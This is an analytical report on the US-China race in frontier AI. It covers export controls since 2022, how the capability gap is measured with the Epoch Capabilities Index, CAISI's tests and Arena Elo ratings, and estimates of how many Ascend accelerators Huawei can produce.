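# Routes by which China could overtake the United States in frontier AI despite export controls

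## What would it mean for China to overtake, and what do the export controls block?

The United States and China are the main competitors in frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, has restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run these models and to the machines that make those chips. Chinese models have nonetheless stayed within months of the American frontier. Whether China could overtake the United States despite the controls depends partly on what "overtake" means, since people use the word for at least four different achievements.

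### Four meanings of overtaking

The easiest form of overtaking to achieve is a higher place on one public leaderboard. A well-known one is Arena, a website where users compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. At the start of August 2026, Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, entered Arena's overall ranking in fifth place, 13 points behind the leader, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, stood second on a separate ranking for web development. Sixteen weeks later, IT之家 listed no Chinese model in the overall top 20. Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model, at 22nd and 39 points behind the leader. Its rating had hardly changed, but newer models from Google, Meta and Anthropic had entered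 above it. These margins are small. By the standard Elo formula, voters prefer the leader about 52% of the time when it is 13 points ahead and about 56% when it is 39 points ahead. IT之家 also cautions that the votes record users' preferences and do not test ability.

A stronger claim would be that the best released model across many kinds of task is Chinese. Researchers assess this with large sets of tests and with indices that combine the results into one scale. American models still lead on these measures.

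The best model in existence may be unreleased. Outsiders cannot test such a model, so China could lead for some time before anyone abroad noticed, and the American lead could be longer than public tests suggest. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) thought that developers' released models were close to their best in 2025, at least among models on sale. They thought OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had probably released their largest models, or had made the private versions they sold by lightly retraining a released one. That judgement does not cover models a company keeps for its own staff, which matter most if they speed up the company's research.

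Finally, China could put AI to wider use across its economy without ever having the best model. *China is running multiple AI races*, from the think tank Brookings, argues that Americans are preoccupied with the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Chinese policymakers and most of the Chinese industry care more about efficient models and adoption, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, and the spending differs accordingly: Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five races, including the sprint for AGI and the integration of AI into the economy and into national security organisations. It describes the American position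 as weaker in the other four than in the sprint for AGI.

A country could therefore lead in adoption but trail in capability, or the reverse. The focus here is mainly on capability, meaning both the best released model and the best unreleased one. The controls are also meant to limit capability. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives two primary objectives: slowing China's development of advanced AI with military potential and impairing its effort to build its own chip industry.

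### Where the computing power goes

Both objectives are based on the premise that AI capability requires compute, the computing power developers use at every stage of a model's life, from training it to running it.

In pretraining, a model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The chips needed follow from simple arithmetic:

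chip-hours = operations ÷ (rated operations per second × share of that speed achieved × 3,600)

Nvidia's H800 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same rated speed as the better-known H100, but has slower memory and links. Denain and Wu assume that developers achieve 15% to 35% of the rated speed in pretraining. At 25%, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 112 million chip-hours, or three months on 50,000 chips, and costs roughly $170 million to $340 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu use. A developer with chips half as fast needs either twice as many chips or six months.

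After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model writes several answers to every question before it learns from any of them, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* by the research firm SemiAnalysis. On long tasks, the model learns little from all this writing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives the example of a million-token task that ends in a pass or a fail. The model gains less than one bit of information from it, which per operation is on the order of a millionth of what pretraining yields. Developers use the method anyway because it produces skills that pretraining alone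 does not. OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same pretrained base, GPT-4o, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of gains to the later training.

Inference is the running of a finished model. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By that December it had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the rated performance of one H100 chip), with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million.

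Research takes far more compute than the final training runs alone. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's in roughly the following year. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data, and unreleased models.

These shares matter because catching up should cost less than overtaking. A company behind the frontier can see which ideas worked for the leader and skip many of the failed experiments, so it should be able to follow at a fraction of the original cost. Once it draws level, it has no one to follow and must pay for its own exploration. The evidence for this is thin so far. MiniMax's high share fits the theory but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

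### What an accelerator consists of

Nearly all of this work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Export controls apply separately to the parts of an accelerator, and Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's chips describes how those parts fit together.

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Its computing power depends heavily on its transistor density, which depends on the process node (the generation of chipmaking technology), and also on its area. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres. Larger dies are also harder to make well, because defects occur at an even rate across a silicon wafer and a larger die is more likely to contain one. The yield (the share of chips that work) therefore drops steeply as dies grow.

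High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic and consists of stacked memory dies, joined to the logic by thousands of very short wires. Two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 illustrate its effect, because they have the same logic but different memory. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes and can read 4 terabytes per second; the 950PR has 128 gigabytes, probably of a cheaper and slower type, and reads 1.6 terabytes per second. Reading the whole memory once takes the 950DT about 36 milliseconds and the 950PR about 80. The difference is tolerable during prefill, the stage of inference in which a model takes in the user's text, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It slows decode, when the model writes its answer one token at a time and has to read its parameters again for each token. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate a lot of text, so a shortage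 of HBM slows training as well as service to customers.

Packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. This lets designers get around the limit on die size. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. A bigger package does more computation, but one faulty joint can waste everything in it.

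Frontier training also depends on the links between chips, because tens of thousands of accelerators must exchange results and any delay leaves their arithmetic units idle. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips into one fast group that fills a rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 weaker chips across 16 racks.

American export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 54,000. TPP does not include memory or the links between chips, so two chips with the same TPP can perform quite differently in practice.

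### The controls since 2022

Most of the controls are licence requirements. An exporter applies to BIS, which reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it normally refuses. The rules also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The main steps, with the input each one touches, are these:

- October 2022, chips and machines. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced licence requirements for advanced chips and for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced logic or memory. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.
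- October 2023, chips and machines. BIS redrew the performance limits for chips, added more types of machine, and extended the chip rules to firms with headquarters in China wherever they operate, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised.
- December 2024, memory and machines. BIS brought HBM under control for the first time, along with 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.
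- January 2025, chips and model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, with a quota for many countries, and controlled the parameters ("weights") of the most advanced closed models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, two days before most of its duties began, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) records.
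- April to July 2025, chips. Nvidia disclosed in April that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to stay within the earlier limits. In July the company said that the government had promised to grant the licences.
- January 2026, chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy, moving Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions.
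- May 2026, chips outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies, a duty dating from November 2023 that the unenforced Diffusion Rule had left in doubt.
- November 2026, rented compute and chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for most shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

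The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an uneven but clear long-term trend towards wider controls, though the pattern differs by input. Each step listed above tightened the rules on machines and memory, but Washington has reversed its policy on finished chips more than once. The rules left a four-year gap for rented compute because they covered shipping a chip but not using it over a network. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored a bill to close that gap, told Congress that the gap gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed the only listed control that applied to models themselves.

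Chinese developers can respond to the export controls by getting more compute or by needing less of it. Huawei and its rivals can build accelerators at home, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can try to make denser chips without the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines it cannot buy. Companies can connect weaker chips in larger clusters and run them on cheap electricity. They can also buy American chips under licence or from smugglers, or rent them in data centres abroad. They can reduce the compute they need by devising better algorithms or by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. All of these routes require skilled researchers unless AI comes to do most of the research, in which case a small lead in models or compute might grow quickly for whichever country holds it.

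## How far behind are the best Chinese models, and how has the gap moved since 2022?

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model that Epoch AI had scored by September 2026. It was four or five months behind the American frontier when Moonshot released it in July, and roughly nine or ten months behind by early December. Other estimates of the gap from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about eight months, largely because analysts use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

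### Turning release dates into a gap

Comparing models from different years requires a scale that lasts. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) seldom lasts, because the best models tend to max it out within one to three years, as Epoch AI explains. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Epoch AI gives each model a single ability score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how steeply scores rise with ability. It chooses the values that best reproduce all the results, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models,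 which work through a problem at length before answering.

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has an ECI of 157.3. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). Kimi K3 came out 5.3 months after the weaker of the two and 4.4 months after the stronger, so its lag is between those two figures.

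The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) published both figures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* but preferred to fit a smooth curve through each country's record-setting models and measure the gap between the curves, which was 6.1 months. This method evens out chance differences in release dates and shows whether the gap is growing. But the result depends on the type of curve, and the fit can hide a sudden change in the trend, so a Chinese company that had just caught up would look further behind than it was.

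Scores have margins of error. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which includes the scores of both OpenAI models. Epoch AI therefore treats models within one point of each other as equal when it compares the two countries. The frontier usually advances a point in less than four weeks, but the allowance can change the measured gap by much more when a Chinese model falls just short of a US model's score. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of it that November, and Kimi K2.5 passed it in late January 2026. China therefore took 6.7 months to match o3 with the allowance and 9.4 months without it.

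The size of the gap also depends on the day it is measured. It grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, then drops when a stronger Chinese model comes out. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was between 7.1 and 7.9 months behind. Kimi K3 cut that gap by almost three months overnight. The average gap over a year will therefore be longer than the gap on the day of a Chinese launch, which is when most headlines about it appear.

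All of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American frontier. It is longer than the backward-looking gap whenever the leader is improving faster. scaling01 calculated it for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected users in April 2026, and estimated the model's ECI at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, a gap of 11 months, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14.

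### The record from GPT-4 to Kimi K3

The ECI starts in January 2023, so it has no figure for October 2022, when the export controls began. We can roughly estimate the gap a month later, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. The earliest dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Epoch AI's trend data, from June 2023, scored 113 on the ECI. The first Chinese model to beat that score was Yi-34B, released by the start-up 01.AI in November 2023. If the GPT-3.5 model used at ChatGPT's launch was about as good as the June 2023 version, China was close to a year behind at the time of the launch.

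The table below uses the strictest rule and Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. It gives the time from each American release to the first Chinese model with an equal or higher score.

| American model | Release | ECI | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
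| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September | More than 5.9 |

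GPT-4 had by far the longest lead. In Epoch AI's own comparison, which uses data to December 2025, China caught up with GPT-4 sooner, in May 2024, after 14 months. That comparison allows the one-point margin and uses older scores. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so the scores of individual models change. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, rose from 144.6 to 146.5 between the two sets of scores. Over the three years to December 2025, when every model at the frontier was American, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

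DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came closest to the best American models. It was the first Chinese model to beat OpenAI's earliest reasoning models, which were four months old. But the full version of OpenAI's o1, released 34 days before R1, scored three points higher. The gap was four months if measured from the release of the newest models R1 beat, or about one month if measured from the release of o1. The newsletter Interconnects attributes the small gap to DeepSeek's quick switch to reasoning models, which put it ahead of many American companies.

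The gap then widened. Chinese developers took seven months to match o1 and more than nine to match o3, but the interval shortened with each of the next three American models in the table. On this index, the gap narrowed in 2026 only to about what it had been at the time of R1.

Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are behind closed ones. This gap is similar to the one between Chinese and American models because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months and eight points behind from January to late May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025.

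The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI randomly redrew the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the draws. When Epoch AI required a higher central score instead, the average gap rose to six months. This is closer to the eight-point difference, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

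### DeepSeek V4 in the US government's tests

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. A week later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, published its results. CAISI (2026) judged V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved:

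| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 32 (estimated from a sample) | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
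| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |

V4 was close to GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics and ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests in those fields. It was far behind on the other three kinds of work, especially at breaking into computer systems and on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language.

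CAISI combined the results with a simpler relative of the ECI's method. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then expressed ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, so the three in which V4 did worst made up three fifths of the total. To convert scores into months, it fitted trend lines to each country's best models, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

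DeepSeek's own tests suggest a much smaller gap, because V4 was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, on the benchmarks in its technical report. The ECI gives a gap close to CAISI's. V4 Pro scored 149.2, less than a point below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored higher, at 151.0, and was between five and six and a half months behind. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek may therefore overstate how far behind China is.

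In September 2025 CAISI compared three older DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber security, where it solved over 20% more tasks. Seven months later, those two fields still made up much of the gap for DeepSeek V4.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

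Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model at its release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of those three models had been out for seven weeks.

Kimi K3 also did well in independent rankings. It came second on the Vals AI index and third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Interconnects. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that it came first on Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website that users see, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 48-point lead over Claude Fable 5 means that voters prefer Kimi K3 about 57% of the time.

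Some analysts concluded that the two countries were level. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But Interconnects still put the gap at three to five months.

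Much of this disagreement comes from using different indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when measured against neighbouring American models, and 2.9 months behind on fitted curves. If those curves continued, Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027. On the ECI, the gap was three to four times as long against neighbouring models and twice as long on fitted curves, and the curves never crossed.

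The two indices measure different skills. Agent work and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models are strong at both. The ECI includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar emphasis to the Artificial Analysis index, with 24 testing agent work or vision and none testing advanced mathematics, long documents or cyber security. scaling01 accepted that Kimi K3 could code about as well as the American frontier models but rejected the wider claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He noted that its preliminary ECI fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and thought this was about what one would expect from a model of its size.

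In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*). But its ECI was 152.0, ten points below Claude Fable 5 and lower than the score Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had already reached in May.

### Why percentages mislead

The best-known claim that China has caught up comes from Stanford University's annual survey of the field, the AI Index. The 2026 edition described the performance gap as "effectively closed" and put the American lead at 2.7%. The leading American model had an Elo rating of 1,503 and the leading Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or about 2.7% of the Chinese rating. That percentage is meaningless because the Elo scale has no natural zero, and only the difference between two ratings affects how often one model is predicted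 to beat the other. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same two models would be rated 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4%.

The difference itself does have a meaning:

chance that voters prefer the leader = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

Stanford's researchers were right that this advantage is small, but two models can get similar shares of users' votes even when one is much more capable, because both answer many of the users' questions well.

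Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

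An ordinary test score at least has a real zero, so the gap can be expressed as a percentage of the leader's score, but that percentage still shrinks as the test becomes too easy. Suppose the leader scores 80 and the follower 72, a shortfall of 10%. A year later they score 95 and 90, and the shortfall is about 5%. But the follower has gone from making 1.4 times as many mistakes as the leader to making twice as many. Whether the gap has halved or grown depends on which measure matters to the user, and neither shows how many months the follower would need to catch up.

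### The gap in December 2026

During the autumn, American companies released much stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the record on the ECI to 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then raised it to 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, came third behind those two models on the Artificial Analysis index.

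The highest Chinese scores in Epoch AI's trend data are 157.3 for Kimi K3, 156.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and 155.2 for the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. As of 5 December, Kimi K3 was nine to ten months behind the American frontier. It had beaten GPT-5.3 Codex, which set the American record ten months earlier, but not the next record-holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, released nine months earlier. Treating Kimi K3 as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, to allow for the margin of error, would shorten the gap to 7.4 months, counted from the following record, GPT-5.5 Pro in April. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

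The gap has grown more when measured in points. Kimi K3 was 5 points below the best American model on the day of its release and is now about 17 below, although the recalculation of the index could shift that by a point or two. At the pace of the past two years, gaining 17 points would take more than 14 months. The gap in months is shorter than that because the best American score rose faster than usual in the autumn.

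These figures may overstate the gap, since the Chinese scores date from 1 September and Chinese companies have released models since. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* that DeepSeek's September model, V4.1-Flash, narrowly beat both Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agent work and coding. But one benchmark is not enough to give V4.1-Flash an overall score, and Kimi K3 was still the top Chinese model on Arena in late November.

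If Moonshot's scores keep rising by 13.8 points a year, the rate scaling01 estimated, a new model in early December would score about 163. No American model had scored above 162.5 before September, so the new model would be six months behind or less. It would be 11 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The forecasting group Sentinel puts the chance that some Chinese model reaches 160 by March 2027 at 73%. An American model first passed that score in April 2026, so a Chinese model that first reached it in March would be about 11 months behind.

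### Disputes over the measurements

The most common objection to estimates of a small gap is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks. They can train on similar questions, or keep adjusting a model until its scores rise, without improving it much for other purposes. Epoch AI warns that this may make its own estimate too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests. The difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's figure of eight fits that explanation.

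V4's weak results on CAISI's private tests do not prove that its public scores are inflated, because the private tests also cover different skills. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI drew from an existing university platform. A model that is weak at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles will do badly on tests of them whether or not anyone has seen the questions. American companies also choose which results to publish. The cause of the weak results hardly matters to someone deciding how far to trust a model with new work, but it matters for a forecast, because more training of the right kind might reduce a real weakness in agent work.

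Outsiders cannot see the tasks in a private test such as PortBench, so they cannot check whether the tasks are fair or whether the test software suits some models better than others. As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. The other non-public test came from an independent organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI has promised a fuller description of PortBench.

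CAISI may also have an incentive to report a wide gap. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, and a wide gap makes both American industry and the controls look successful. Announcing the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered such evaluations of Chinese models.

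The 2026 evaluation is more restrained, and some of its findings favour DeepSeek. For example, V4 cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The best support for its main result comes from Epoch AI, a private research organisation that uses different tests and also places V4 about level with GPT-5. China Daily has an interest in the opposite conclusion, and its 3% figure has no comparable support.

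Unreleased models are harder to account for. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, two months before any American company put a model with a similar score on general sale. Counting from that date would barely change the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3, because GPT-5.4 Pro surpassed Kimi K3's score only nine days later. It would add about six weeks to the time China needs to match Mythos Preview itself. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, and thought longer safety testing in the United States might hide another month of the American lead.

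Chinese companies could also be holding models back, although Denain and Wu's judgement of MiniMax and Z.ai suggests otherwise for 2025. Chinese developers have less compute to use on models they do not intend to sell. If they release their best models sooner than US companies do, public scores make the gap look smaller than it is.

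## How many AI chips can Huawei and its Chinese rivals make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Together they will have the rated computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship that year. Huawei has more orders than it can fill. It is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US rules have kept the main foreign manufacturers from selling HBM to China since December 2024, and Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity.

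### The Ascend chips

Huawei's most advanced chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each to 128 gigabytes of HBM. The Ascend 950PR, designed for prefill and recommendation systems, followed in early 2026. Huawei scheduled the 950DT, designed for decode and training, for the last quarter of that year. Huawei announced both chips and two successors, the 960 and the 970, in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), and promised that each generation would double the computing power of the last.

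The table compares these chips with two Nvidia chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power used in US export controls. The 910C's TPP is calculated from Xu's figure of 300 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a system of 384 chips.

| Chip | Available | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
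| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 8 or more |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 32,000 | 14.4 |

The 950 is weaker than the 910C by this measure. Huawei shrank the two logic dies to about 400 square millimetres each, probably to raise the yield. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but for the 950 Huawei depends much more on SMIC, whose less mature process makes large dies expensive. The 950 does add support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values. It performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on models that are accurate enough in the 8-bit format. The 910C does not support that format natively, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, about 0.8 × 10¹⁵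 operations per second.

The B300 performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second as either version of the 950. Epoch AI expected that ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027, when Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, replaces the B300. That figure compares Rubin with the 950 because Huawei had planned to release the 960 at the end of 2027. In September 2026 the company moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and scheduled the 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026). If the 960DT arrives on time and is twice as fast as the 950, Rubin will be just under nine times as fast as Huawei's best chip.

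Launching the 960DT early would add little to the total computing power Huawei can produce while HBM is scarce. According to Xu's specifications, a 960 has twice the computing power of a full-size 950DT but also needs twice the memory (288 gigabytes instead of 144), so a given supply of HBM yields the same computing power in either chip.

### Counting the output for 2026

Epoch AI works out Huawei's production from the memory available for each model.

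The 950PR does not need HBM. Its memory appears to resemble LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, makes in large quantities. Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 units comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has enough stockpiled foreign HBM left to make about 430,000 more 910Cs. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this, or 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, allowing for packages that failed. The remaining 45 million or so is enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM went into the 2025 chips, which left more of the stockpile unused.

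The 950DT requires newer memory than the stockpile contains. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, can supply enough memory for 240,000 units with 96 gigabytes each, and that HBM smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 more.

Epoch AI counts each 950 as 0.51 H100-equivalents, based on its 8-bit speed, and each 910C as about 0.79, based on its 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
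|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, extended by smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

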